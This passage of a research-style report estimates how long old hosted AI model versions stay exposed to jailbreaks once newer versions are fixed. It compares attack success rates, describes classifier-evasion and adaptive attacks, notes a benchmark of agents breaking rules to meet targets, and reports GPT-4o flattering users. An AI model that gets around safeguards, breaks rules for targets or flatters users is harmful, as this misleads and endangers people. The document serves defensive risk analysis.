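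The biggest weakness of the comparison is that Franco tested Fable 5.1 with a newer attacking model from the same Qwen family, some months after testing the other two. Franco argues that a better attacker should have raised success rates about equally for every attack. Instead, the persuasion rate was 18 times as high on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, while the tree search rate was less than twice as high. For child-safety requests, the tree search rate fell from 10.2% to 5.5%.

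This argument is only partly convincing. Persuasion attacks are limited to one try, so they depend heavily on how well the attacking model writes, whereas tree search can make up for poor writing with more attempts. An attacker that writes better could therefore raise the persuasion rate much more than the tree search rate. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco hasn't done so and stands by only the direction of the difference. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 faced the same attacker, so comparing them avoids this problem, and the newer model failed less than half as often.

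The last two rows of the table leave out empty responses, which can never count as harmful. Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty response to 91% of attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76% and Fable 5 to 56%. When Fable 5 responded, tree search worked on it almost as often as on Opus 4.8. An attacker gains nothing from an empty response, so the first three rows are the better guide to exposure through that gateway. But if a classifier caused the empty responses, the same snapshot could fail at the higher rate shown in the last two rows on a host that doesn't run the classifier.

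Attack success rates also differed widely between kinds of harm, which the overall rates don't show. Attacks on cybersecurity requests succeeded 9.24% of the time on Opus 4.8, 0.28% on Fable 5 and 1.17% on Fable 5.1. For requests to develop exploits, the rate was 21.9% on Opus 4.8 and zero on both Fable models. Opus 4.8's weakness here also matters for Fable 5, which falls back to Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, at 45.6%, and Fable 5 was the weakest of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. Some successes are less serious than others, and one confirmed example on Opus 4.8 was a general question about a type of software flaw that security courses teach.

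Fixed disguises such as ciphers and role-play succeeded in only 0.17% of about 47,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. That low rate doesn't necessarily contradict the 91 jailbreaks that 0DIN counted on Opus 4.8. 0DIN may count a jailbreak that works on only a few requests, while Franco's rate is an average over thousands of requests and six generic disguises.

### Versions from other providers

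Timm and colleagues, who work with the safety research group FAR.AI, found mixed results when they compared Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5. They built 1,500 attacks by combining known techniques and tested them on requests in five areas: cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and explosive weapons. They called an attack *universal* if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in an area. The attacks an expert put together included ten universal attacks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

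The judges in this test missed 23% of the real successes on Grok 4.3. The team didn't check the judges' error rate on Grok 4.5, so a small difference between the versions could come from judging errors. The team also found no universal jailbreaks on Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or their successors, so the test can't rank these models. The test left out adaptive attacks, which accounted for most of the successes Franco found on Opus 4.8.

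OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The older model failed to refuse almost five times as often. OpenAI chose the attacks and doesn't describe them, so the ratio may not hold for other attacks.

Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, some of OpenAI's scores for difficult conversations, which aren't necessarily jailbreaks, rose and others fell. The share of acceptable answers rose from 71% to 82% for harassment but fell from 100% to 92.5% for extremism. The score for hate fell from 94% to 87% between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI traced this fall to requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow, and without that check the score would have looked like a regression.

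Newer versions generally seem harder to jailbreak. In *JailMeter*, which covers eleven attack methods and twelve GPT and Llama models, attack success rates were generally lower for newer models. But the exceptions are large enough that each new version still needs to be tested. If a new version is weaker against the harm that matters most to an application, a forced upgrade can increase that application's exposure. For example, a company that runs a chat service for vulnerable people would want to test Fable 5.1 for psychological manipulation before moving from Fable 5.

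An upgrade can also change how a model behaves when nobody attacks it. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares old and new models from nine families on 40 tasks that pressure an AI agent to break rules to meet a target. The rate of serious violations fell in five families and rose in four. Only two changes were clearly larger than chance would explain, and both were increases. The rate rose from 40.0% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, and from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. The benchmark doesn't measure jailbreaks, but a developer whose host automatically upgrades an application gets the new behavior too.

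### Robustness and capability

An attack success rate measures *robustness*, or how well the safeguards resist attacks. How much an attacker gains when the safeguards fail depends on the model's *capability*. An old version may be easy to jailbreak but give a vague or wrong answer. It may also have a low attack success rate only because it can't follow a complicated attack, as happened with some of the smaller models in *JailMeter*.

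Some jailbreaks lower the quality of a model's answers, a drop researchers call the *jailbreak tax*. In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), some attacks cut the usefulness of the answers by up to 91%, and more capable Llama models lost no less than weaker ones. But Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that more capable Claude models lost less. They applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless science questions, mostly about biology, and compared the models' scores with their scores without a jailbreak. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its score on average, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. Many of the jailbreaks used ciphers, which weaker models often failed to decode.

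A strong attack may barely reduce the model's performance. Zhu and colleagues also used an automated search for text that gets an attack past the classifiers. It evaded Anthropic's biology classifier in 92% to 100% of tests on Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and it reduced Opus 4.6's score by 2%. On average across the 28 jailbreaks, Opus 4.6 still scored higher than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. An old flagship model could likewise be more useful to an attacker than a newer small model.

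These were multiple-choice questions, so the losses may differ for real harmful projects. The losses were larger on questions that needed more reasoning, and averaged 40% in an early experiment in which a model carried out a task as an agent. A tester can measure the loss on an old version in the same way, by applying the jailbreak to harmless questions of similar difficulty and checking how many answers are correct.

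A new version can be harder to jailbreak than the old one but more dangerous once jailbroken. OpenAI says Astra is its first model able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. One successful jailbreak of Astra could therefore do more harm than several of GPT-5.6 Sol. For easier tasks, the extra capability may make no difference. For example, both Fable 5 and older Claude models could produce the exploit demonstration.

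The table shows what each result of a paired test justifies.

| Result | What it warrants |
|---|---|
| The fixed jailbreak still works on the old version | Treat the exposure window as open on that route |
| More known attacks work on the old version | Treat it as weaker against those attacks, and run adaptive attacks before calling it weaker overall |
| Adaptive attacks succeed more often on the old version | Treat it as weaker for the kinds of harm in the test |
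| Attacks succeed more often on the new version | Don't count an upgrade as a safety gain until the provider has fixed the new version |
| The ranking changes with the kind of harm or the judging rule | Report each result separately and make no overall ranking |
| No attack succeeds in 300 independent attempts | Put the success rate for those attacks below about 1%, and claim nothing about other attacks |
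| The old version is easy to jailbreak but gives poor answers | Lower the estimate of harm for that task only, and repeat the test with an attack that affects the answers less |

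## Calculating the exposure

An estimate of exposure depends on which routes to the old version are open, how many applications still use them, whether the fix covers them, and how often attacks succeed. The two kinds of attacker need separate calculations. Exposure to customer misuse is a length of time, while exposure to attacks on applications is an expected number of successful attacks.

### The window on one route

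Both calculations start from the window on a single route *r*:

*W*(*r*) = min(*C*(*r*), *B*(*r*)) − *F*

*F* is the date of the fix on the current version, *C*(*r*) is the date the host stops serving the old version on route *r*, and *B*(*r*) is the date a backported fix starts to protect the old version on that route. The window runs from *F* to the earlier of *C*(*r*) and *B*(*r*), or to *C*(*r*) if nobody backports the fix. If the end date is before *F*, the window is zero. For example, if a provider fixes a jailbreak on March 1 and the host will close the old version on August 28, the window is 180 days. If the provider backports the fix on March 8, the window is 7 days.

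Hosts publish most of the closing dates, but often only the provider knows *F* and *B*. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies set their own timelines for updating safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act on a report. For *F*, an outsider can use the first date on which a test showed the jailbreak failing on the current version. The real fix may have come earlier, so this can make the window look too short. It is safer to assume that the old version has no backport until a test on that route shows one.

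### Customer misuse

A customer can misuse the old version until the last useful route closes, so the window for customer misuse is the longest one on the list:

*M* = max *W*(*r*), taken over every route *r* in *V*

*V* is the set of useful routes. A route is useful if the attacker can access it, the jailbreak works on it, and its answers are good enough to help the attacker.

The exposure window depends on which accounts the attacker already has. Suppose Anthropic had fixed a jailbreak in its newer models on September 28, 2026 and left Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it was. Anthropic retired Sonnet 4.5 from its own API on November 30, so the window there would be 63 days. Existing Amazon Bedrock customers can use the model until April 8, 2027, so their window would be 192 days. Google hasn't published a closing date for the route it manages, so *M* is at least 192 days for an attacker who already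 has the right accounts. For someone who opens an account after the fix, it is probably 63 days.

It is often uncertain whether the answers are good enough, since some jailbreaks make a model less capable. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, discussed the conflicting studies of this effect in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* and concluded that nobody should rely on it for safety. A doubtful route should therefore stay in *V* until someone has tested it.

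A filter that stops most attacks doesn't remove a route from *V* either, because it slows down a determined customer without closing the exposure window. If a filter blocks 90% of attempts and its mistakes are independent, a customer who tries 22 times has a 90% chance of getting through at least once. In practice, the mistakes aren't independent, and the host may ban the account before the 22nd attempt.

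FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models from different companies. An attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, so overall security depends heavily on the weakest models available. FAR.AI estimated that finding a reusable jailbreak for cyberattacks would cost $24 on Grok 4.5 and probably more than $14,000 on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. However, if *V* includes other companies' models, *M* measures how long anyone can get that kind of help anywhere, instead of how long one provider's fix stays incomplete. For many kinds of help, that period has no foreseeable end.

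### A dated example with Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and its retirement table lists the retirement date for Opus 4.7 as "not sooner than April 16, 2027". A jailbreak that works on Opus 4.7 but fails on Fable 5 therefore has an exposure window of at least 311 days on Anthropic's own platforms, unless the company backports the fix or withdraws Opus 4.7 early.

The window could have started earlier or could end later. Anthropic may have fixed the jailbreak before Fable 5, in Opus 4.8. It may also keep Opus 4.7 available after April 16, as it kept Haiku 4.5 past its earliest retirement date. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, so if it hasn't announced the retirement by February 15, 2027, the window will exceed 311 days. Bedrock and the Google-managed route set their own retirement dates and may keep the model available longer.

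Applying the 311 days to a particular jailbreak requires running that jailbreak on both models, and nobody has published results from such a test. Hall gives only totals of 130 working jailbreaks on Opus 4.7 and at least 11 on Fable 5. Because 0DIN hadn't finished testing Fable 5, the difference of 119 may include untested jailbreaks as well as ones that stopped working.

In one case with published results for both new and old models, Anthropic blocked an exploit demonstration on Fable 5 but not on its older models. Fable 5 returned to service with the new classifier on July 1, which makes the window on Opus 4.7 at least 289 days. Opus 4.8 could also produce the demonstration, and Anthropic won't retire it before May 28, 2027, so *M* is at least 331 days. These long windows are no cause for alarm, because Anthropic considered the demonstration routine and rival models could produce it too.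 The number of days alone doesn't distinguish a nearly harmless exposure like this from a dangerous one.

### Attacks on applications

For attacks on applications, the useful unit is the *application-day*, which is one application running on the old version for one day while the jailbreak still works. The expected number of successful attacks is

*S* = Σ *λ*(*r*) × *s*(*r*) × *A*(*r*), added up over all routes

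Here *λ*(*r*) is the number of attacks per application per day, *s*(*r*) is the share of those attacks that succeed when no new filter is in place, and *A*(*r*) is the number of application-days on the route. *A*(*r*) is the sum of *n*(*r*, *d*), the number of applications still on the old version on day *d*, over all days in the window. If a partial filter stops a share *q* of attacks on a given day, that day counts as 1 − *q* of a day.

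Suppose 1,000 applications have pinned an old snapshot when the provider releases the fix, and their number halves every 90 days. A remaining-use curve from a real host would replace this assumption. Adding up the applications under the curve until a shutdown on day *T* gives

*A* = 1,000 × (90 / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−*T*/90))

The part before the last bracket is about 130,000, which is the total if the host never shuts the version down. If the host shuts it down after 180 days, the last bracket is 0.75 and the total is about 97,000. If the host shuts it down after 60 days, the last bracket is 0.37 and the total is about 48,000.

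A filter that stops 90% of attacks from day 7 reduces exposure more than either shutdown. The first seven days contribute about 6,800 application-days. After that, the filter lets through 10% of attacks, so the remaining 90,600 application-days count as about 9,100, and the total is equivalent to about 16,000.

The calculation is simpler if nobody migrates early, because the number of applications stays at 1,000 until the shutdown. Any estimate should include this case, since Kim found that an estimated 82% of recorded migrations came after the old model had shut down.

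| What the provider does | Half the applications leave every 90 days | Nobody leaves early |
|---|---|---|
| Shuts down after 180 days | 97,000 | 180,000 |
| Shuts down after 60 days | 48,000 | 60,000 |
| Shuts down after 180 days, with a 90% filter from day 7 | 16,000 | 24,300 |
| Shuts down after 60 days, with a 90% filter from day 7 | 10,900 | 12,300 |

Some customers will probably leave quickly and others will stay until the shutdown. If 500 of the applications halve in number every 30 days and the other 500 stay until the end, the total is about 111,000 application-days for a 180-day shutdown and 46,000 for a 60-day one. Different assumptions about migration can change the 180-day figure by tens of thousands, but they change the 60-day figure much less because customers have less time to behave differently.

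With a 180-day shutdown and steady migration, backporting the filter on day 30 instead of day 7 raises the total exposure from 16,000 to about 34,000, because most of the exposure comes before the filter starts.

To estimate successful attacks from application-days, suppose each application receives one attempt every 100 days and one attempt in 20 succeeds. The 97,000 application-days then give about 49 successful attacks, and the filter reduces that to about 8. These totals treat all applications alike, so a host that knows which ones handle medical records or payments should give those more weight.

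Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 applications run on a second host, which keeps the old version open for 365 days, while the first host closes it after 180. With steady migration, the total rises from about 97,400 application-days to 98,600, or just over 1%. If nobody leaves early, it rises by 5%. But the window for customer misuse doubles from 180 days to 365, whatever share of the traffic the second host carries. A provider that works from traffic figures could reasonably leave the second host out of its estimate of attacks on applications, but leaving it out of the estimate for customer misuse would understate the window by about half.

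### How the risk changes as a version ages

The danger changes over the window, because people keep learning how to attack a frozen model while the help it offers becomes easier to get elsewhere. The calculations so far treat every day as equally dangerous.

Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreak severity works fairly well for separating the ways an old version's exposure changes over time. Anthropic announced the scale with the return of Fable 5 and was drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. On an old version that receives no new safeguards, a jailbreak can only become easier to find and to turn into an attack. Its gain over existing tools shrinks with time, because those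 tools include every other model on the market.

Finding a jailbreak takes money or skill, but once someone publishes it, others need only the time to look it up. Timm and colleagues point out that a real attacker may need only one universal jailbreak, not hundreds, so they estimate the cost of finding a single one. There is some evidence of a market in jailbreaks for models that are no longer the newest. Around the release of Fable 5, ZeroFox's *Flash Report* noted offers of jailbreaks for Claude 4.6 and Opus 4.8 on a Telegram channel. ZeroFox calls these jailbreaks "alleged", and some sellers surely have no working jailbreak.

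The tools for inventing new jailbreaks improve as well. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, had language models attack each other in more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. They first removed the attackers' own safety training so that they wouldn't refuse to take part. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and found that the attack success rate depends mainly on the gap between attacker and target. Their median curve is

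logit(*ASR*) = 1.73 *δ* − 0.79

*ASR* is the share of harmful requests on which the best of up to 25 attempts succeeds, logit(*x*) is ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)), and *δ* is the logit of the attacker's test score minus the logit of the target's.

An attacking model that scores 62% on the test, about the level of the strongest attackers in the study, would succeed on 9% of requests against an old model that scores 80%. The rate would rise to 31% for a later attacking model that also scores 80%, and to 56% for one that scores 88%. Because the success rate rises even though the old model hasn't changed, Panfilov and colleagues recommend testing existing systems again whenever someone releases a much stronger open model.

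The last two rates assume that the curve also holds for attackers stronger than any in the study. Four early Llama models with heavy safety training resisted attacks much better than the curve predicts, so a well-defended old version may resist attacks for longer. Still, an attack success rate measured at an old version's launch is likely to be too low a year later.

A backported filter can also become less effective over time. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a jailbreak detector on one month of chatbot conversations from 2023 and then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. When they retrained a detector every week on its own past judgments, with no new human labels, it missed only 0.3% over the whole period while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless prompts. The jailbreaks were single messages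 people had written by hand, and the study assumed the writers weren't trying to evade the detector. Attackers who were trying to evade a filter would presumably make it less effective sooner.

In the example with 1,000 applications, suppose nobody updates the filter and the share of attacks it misses rises steadily from 10% on day 7 to 30% on day 180. The total then rises from 16,000 to about 23,000 with steady migration, and from 24,300 to 41,600 if nobody leaves early. The filter is still more effective than a 60-day shutdown without one, but by a much smaller margin.

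An old version adds less help for a misuser as open-weight models improve. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones at four to eight months, and says the gap has narrowed over two years. The exposure window for Opus 4.7 is at least ten months, so an open-weight model may match its general ability before Anthropic retires it. Once one does, a misuser gains little from using Opus 4.7 in particular. This estimate is based on general measures of capability, and an open-weight model can match Opus 4.7 on average but still be worse at the specific task an attacker cares about.

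Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, give a model of misuse that has a place for each of these changes. The expected damage per year is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *w*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of serious attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *w*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attacker who spends time *t* succeeds. The *uplift* from an AI model is *R* with the model available minus *R* without it.

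In this calculation, safeguards work by delaying attackers. Suppose a project would take 30 days with an unrestricted model, and getting past the safeguards takes another 20. An attacker needs 50 days to reach the same chance of success, and some attackers give up before then. A published jailbreak for an old version removes most of those 20 days for anyone who can still access that version. Attackers can then choose between the old version with almost no delay and a more capable version with a long delay.

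Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, using example values for all the inputs. Risk took about three months to cross the threshold they set, because attackers needed time to carry out their projects. If a host announced an old version's retirement on the day such a jailbreak appeared, 60 days' notice would remove the version before risk crossed the threshold, but 180 days' notice would be too long. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and its attackers are novices who spend at least two weeks on an attempt. Even 60 days' notice would be far too long if attackers could cause harm within a few days.

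### Do some capabilities stay dangerous?

Mcmurchie (2026) argues in *You can't patch yesterday's AI* that old models won't become safe with time. Providers don't apply new safety work to earlier models, so Mcmurchie predicts that jailbreaking Claude Fable 5.2 will be trivial by 2035. Some of its capabilities, especially biological ones, will still be "just as deadly in 2035 as they are today". The argument holds only if people can still access the model, its safeguards have become easy to break, and its capabilities can still do as much harm.

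Mcmurchie's argument is weakest on access when the model is hosted. Anthropic could retire Fable 5.2 as early as November 2027, and it retired Sonnet 4.5 fourteen months after release. Anthropic hopes to make past models available again some day, but it could then protect them with the classifiers it has by that time. Mcmurchie partly anticipates this objection and adds that the danger needn't come from Fable 5.2 itself, since an open equivalent would pose the same danger. This argument is much stronger, but it applies to downloadable models, whose exposure window never closes and isn't affected by shortening the life of a hosted version.

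Mcmurchie's evidence on jailbreaking comes from playing with old models and finding them easy to break. Panfilov and colleagues' results support the general point for models whose safeguards stay frozen. The point doesn't necessarily hold for hosted models, because a provider can update the classifiers around old weights. Some providers evidently don't always do this, so "safety isn't backdated" fairly describes a common practice, but not a technical limit.

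Whether the harm stays the same depends on how fast the target changes, and software changes quickly. Microsoft alone fixed more than 600 vulnerabilities in July 2026, a record, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). An exploit that an old model can write today will be useless against most well-maintained systems in 2035, though many badly maintained ones will still be running. An old model could also look for flaws in new software, but defenders will already have searched for them with better models. The attack on a country's air traffic control in Mcmurchie's post, which the post presents as a guess, therefore seems a less lasting threat than the biological examples.

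A method for making a pathogen that works now will probably still work in nine years, because the human body, unlike software, isn't updated every month. Anthropic also seems to regard parts of biology as a special case. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that when the company loosened Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, it kept the restrictions on dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The damage from a pathogen can still fall if vaccines arrive sooner or if companies that make DNA to order get better at screening their customers. In the model of Clymer and colleagues, such measures reduce *D* or *p*(*t*) without changing the AI model.

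An old version can stop adding to the danger even if the capability stays just as deadly. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of success without AI and a 5% chance with the old model, an uplift of four percentage points. If other tools later raise everyone's chance to 5%, the old model's uplift falls to zero, although the total danger is five times what it was before any of these tools existed. Mcmurchie is probably right about the total danger in biology, but the uplift measures how much an old hosted version adds to it. That uplift is likely to be largest soon after the fix and to last until a comparable model is freely available. In biology that could take longer than the general gap of four to eight months, if developers of open models remove dangerous knowledge or hold models back.

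### Which inputs matter most

The estimate for attacks on applications multiplies three uncertain numbers. Suppose the highest plausible attack frequency is 100 times the lowest, since hosts rarely publish anything about it, and the success rate varies 30-fold, which is about the difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on cybersecurity requests in the AI4I study. The number of application-days varies about twofold between steady migration and none. If the errors are independent, each number's share of the total uncertainty is proportional to the square of the logarithm of its high-to-low ratio.

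| Input | Highest estimate divided by lowest | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Attack frequency | 100 | 64% |
| Success rate | 30 | 35% |
| Application-days | 2 | 1% |

The combined range is about 320-fold. Migration is the easiest of the three inputs for a host to measure, but perfect data on it would barely narrow the range. The hundredfold range for attack frequency is a guess, but even if it were tenfold, application-days would account for only 3% of the uncertainty.

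The success rate is hard to estimate precisely because it varies widely with the version and the kind of harm. Davies reported that the time his team at UK AISI needed to jailbreak some companies' models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in about six months. Testing the exact snapshot with the attack in question therefore gives a much better estimate than using a figure from a neighboring version.

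Comparisons between two ways of closing the window are much more reliable than the totals, because attack frequency and success rate cancel out if they stay constant. Shutting the old version down after 60 days leaves about half as many successful attacks as shutting it down after 180, whether the total is 5 or 5,000. If no one migrates early, it leaves a third as many.

The cancellation fails if attacks on each application become more frequent over time. Suppose the number of applications halves every 90 days, while the number of attacks on each one doubles because attackers search for those that remain. The total number of attacks per day then stays constant, and the figures are the same as if nobody had left early. This is a second reason to calculate the case in which nobody leaves early, even for customers known to migrate quickly.

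For customer misuse, almost all the uncertainty comes from routes whose closing date or coverage nobody has established. *M* depends only on the latest closing date, so one unknown date leaves it uncertain even if all the others are exact. In the Sonnet 4.5 example, a single announcement by Google could settle *M* or extend it by months, and a private arrangement that no table lists could extend it further. An estimate should therefore state *M* as "at least" a given number of days and name the route that prevents a firmer answer.

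## Weighing the reasons to keep old models available

Shutting down an old version sooner reduces its exposure, but also takes it away from people who would never misuse it, including researchers repeating an experiment, makers of medical devices, and people who like talking to that particular model. Some critics also object to retirement for the model's own sake.

Most of these reasons don't require a provider to accept prompts from anyone with an account. The provider could give access only to researchers, or to people who apply and explain why they need it. It could also keep the model open to everyone but protect it with the provider's current classifiers, or store the weights without giving anyone access to the model.

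### Repeating published research

In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a code-writing model. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 computer science papers with Codex in their abstracts and argued that nobody could now check or build on them. A researcher who got a different result with a newer model couldn't tell whether the original paper was wrong or the models differed. OpenAI then offered continued access, but only to researchers it approved and only "for a limited period of time".

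Notice periods are longer now, but peer review is slow enough that providers still retire models before papers that use them are published. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, searched the abstracts of biomedical papers published between 2022 and March 2026 and found 8,931 mentions of the 50 most common models. In 42% of these, the provider had already retired the model when the paper appeared or was due to retire it within two years. A third of the 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after Anthropic had retired it.

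The 42% figure is out of date because the study treated GPT-4o as having no retirement date, and OpenAI has since announced one. Counting every mention of GPT-4o would raise the share to 56%, though some of the earliest papers fall outside the two-year limit. The study itself used the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud to read the abstracts, and Microsoft had scheduled that snapshot to retire within weeks of the paper's release. However, Wolfrath and colleagues, like Kim, used only the makers' retirement dates, so some of these models may have stayed available longer on Bedrock.

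Some findings don't depend on the model staying available. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out that a closed model is enough to show that something is possible, or to produce an answer that people can check directly, such as a proof. But a paper on how accurately GPT-4 diagnoses a disease makes a claim about GPT-4, and testing that claim requires the same model. A newer version is a poor substitute. One experiment the paper cites compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as they stood in March 2023 with the versions released that June, and found that their performance at recognizing prime numbers had changed by as much as 60%.

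Even with the same model, a rerun may not give the same result. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, had eight open models list the rules and conditions in a prompt, several times each. For 72% of the prompt-model pairs, the runs didn't all list the same items. Within ten weeks, four of the eight models were no longer available from the service Sarkar had used. Others can still run the weights elsewhere, but different hardware or settings may change the answers. Sarkar recommends publishing the raw outputs, which would let readers recheck the scoring after a model becomes unavailable, though they couldn't try new prompts.

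Researcher access would meet most of this need. A replication usually takes a limited number of prompts over a limited time, and the provider knows who is sending them. *Structured Access for Third Party Research*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that online access controlled by the provider makes misuse much easier to prevent. But the provider then chooses who may check its claims, which was one of the complaints about Codex. It may be least inclined to approve an independent critic with no university post. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that providers commit to keeping exact versions available for a reasonable period, and knew of no provider that did.

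Serving the old model behind current classifiers would help many researchers, but it changes the system they are studying. A 2026 biology classifier might block questions about viruses that reached the model in a 2024 study. If the API marks blocked responses, as Anthropic's usually does, a researcher can separate the classifier's refusals from the model's answers, but that isn't enough for someone studying how the old model itself handled those questions.

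Wolfrath and colleagues prefer that researchers use open-weight models and archive the weights with the paper. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) recommends only that studies of closed models include at least one open-source model for comparison. Both are good advice for new studies. Releasing the weights of a retired closed model so that old studies can be reproduced would be much worse for exposure, because nobody could ever fully withdraw access to them.

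Safety researchers also need old versions for paired tests against newer ones. Retiring a version makes it harder to find out whether its successors are any safer. Here too, access for a few approved testers would be enough.

### Products that a regulator has checked

A medical device maker may have tested its device with one particular AI model and obtained permission to sell it on that basis. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers devices that contain another company's software in its guidance *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023). Under this guidance, the maker should test the device with the exact software version it will use and with every other version it allows. If a failure could kill or seriously injure someone, the maker should also show how it will keep the software working if the developer changes it or stops supporting it.

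The guidance covers any generally available software component whose life cycle the device maker doesn't fully control, which seems to include hosted language models, though it isn't binding and doesn't discuss them. Some of FDA's questions are hard to answer for a hosted model. For example, FDA asks where the maker will store the software, but a maker using a hosted model has no copy to store. Ideally, the device should also check at startup that it has the right version and shut down safely if it doesn't. The device could check the model name in a response, but that wouldn't detect a change to the classifiers around the model.

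Replacing the model can also require a new regulatory submission. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and generally requires a further submission when the maker changes it. A maker can prepare for some changes by filing a *predetermined change control plan* that describes them. Even so, Anthropic's current 60 days' notice is very short for testing a replacement and preparing a submission.

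However, FDA's guidance makes the device maker responsible for coping when the software's developer withdraws an old version, and does not require the developer to keep it running. A company that builds a medical product on a model with a published earliest retirement date has accepted, or should have accepted, the risk of withdrawal. The guidance also calls for a current list of the software's known defects. A working jailbreak arguably belongs on that list, because a device can pass every test on its old snapshot and still be easy to attack.

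The rules for hosted models may change soon. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* says one question covers updates to a third party's model, because the vendor, rather than the device maker, may trigger the change. Comments were due October 19, 2026, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026).

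GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* describes stricter draft rules from European drug regulators, under which medicine manufacturers shouldn't use large language models in critical applications. The European Medicines Agency was reconsidering that restriction in mid-2026. If the final rules keep the ban, nobody will need an old hosted model for that purpose.

A private contract for dedicated capacity, which OpenAI already offers in some cases, would meet device makers' needs without keeping the old model open to the public. The customer would send a narrow range of requests and could tell the provider what normal traffic looks like. Access by request would work similarly. Current classifiers could also run in front of the model, but the maker would need warning of each classifier change so it could repeat its tests. Small companies would lose the most, because they may not be able to afford reserved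 capacity. The contract wouldn't protect a device that reads text from outsiders, so its maker would still need to test it against known attacks.

### Users attached to GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and VentureBeat later reported that some people had relied on GPT-4o as a confidant or even a romantic partner. OpenAI soon brought it back for paying subscribers. Some had asked for more time to move their creative work, and some preferred the model's warmth (OpenAI, 2026). On February 13, 2026, the company removed it from ChatGPT again. It gave 15 days' notice, although VentureBeat had reported that OpenAI promised substantial notice.

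OpenAI justified removing GPT-4o by citing its 0.1% share of daily users, which probably understates the demand. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers, so if the company counted all users, most had no access to it. ChatGPT also has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% may be hundreds of thousands of people. But a small group's strong feelings aren't in themselves a reason to run a model forever, and OpenAI had tried to give later models a similar warmth.

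The more serious argument against keeping GPT-4o is that its appeal was part of what made it unsafe. In November 2025, an OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon called it "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon, then apologized for the wording but not the argument. According to VentureBeat's summary of the argument, training had rewarded responses that people found gratifying, so the model tended to flatter users, mirror their emotions and reinforce delusions. On this view, the same training led users to campaign against the model's retirement.

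This is one researcher's opinion, and the campaign alone can't confirm it, because people also campaign for products that are good for them. Many GPT-4o users had ordinary reasons, such as a writing routine that worked. But the criticism explains why the usual narrower arrangements fit this case badly. Classifiers that block requests about weapons don't prevent flattery, and a filter that removed the flattery might remove what these users wanted to keep. Researcher access and stored weights wouldn't help these users either.

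The best fit is probably optional access in the provider's own app, where the provider writes the system prompt and can step in when a conversation goes badly. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a similar option that lets organizations turn on certain older models for a limited transition period. A deadline gives people time to switch models but disappoints those who don't want to switch. If the critics are right about the model, a deadline may still be the kinder choice for some of those users.

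Removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT did very little to reduce customer misuse. OpenAI withdrew a chat version of the model from its API three days later, but the dated GPT-4o snapshots stay there for another eleven months. OpenAI has less control over the model's instructions in the API than it had in ChatGPT, because API customers write them.

### Anthropic's commitments and Claude Opus 3

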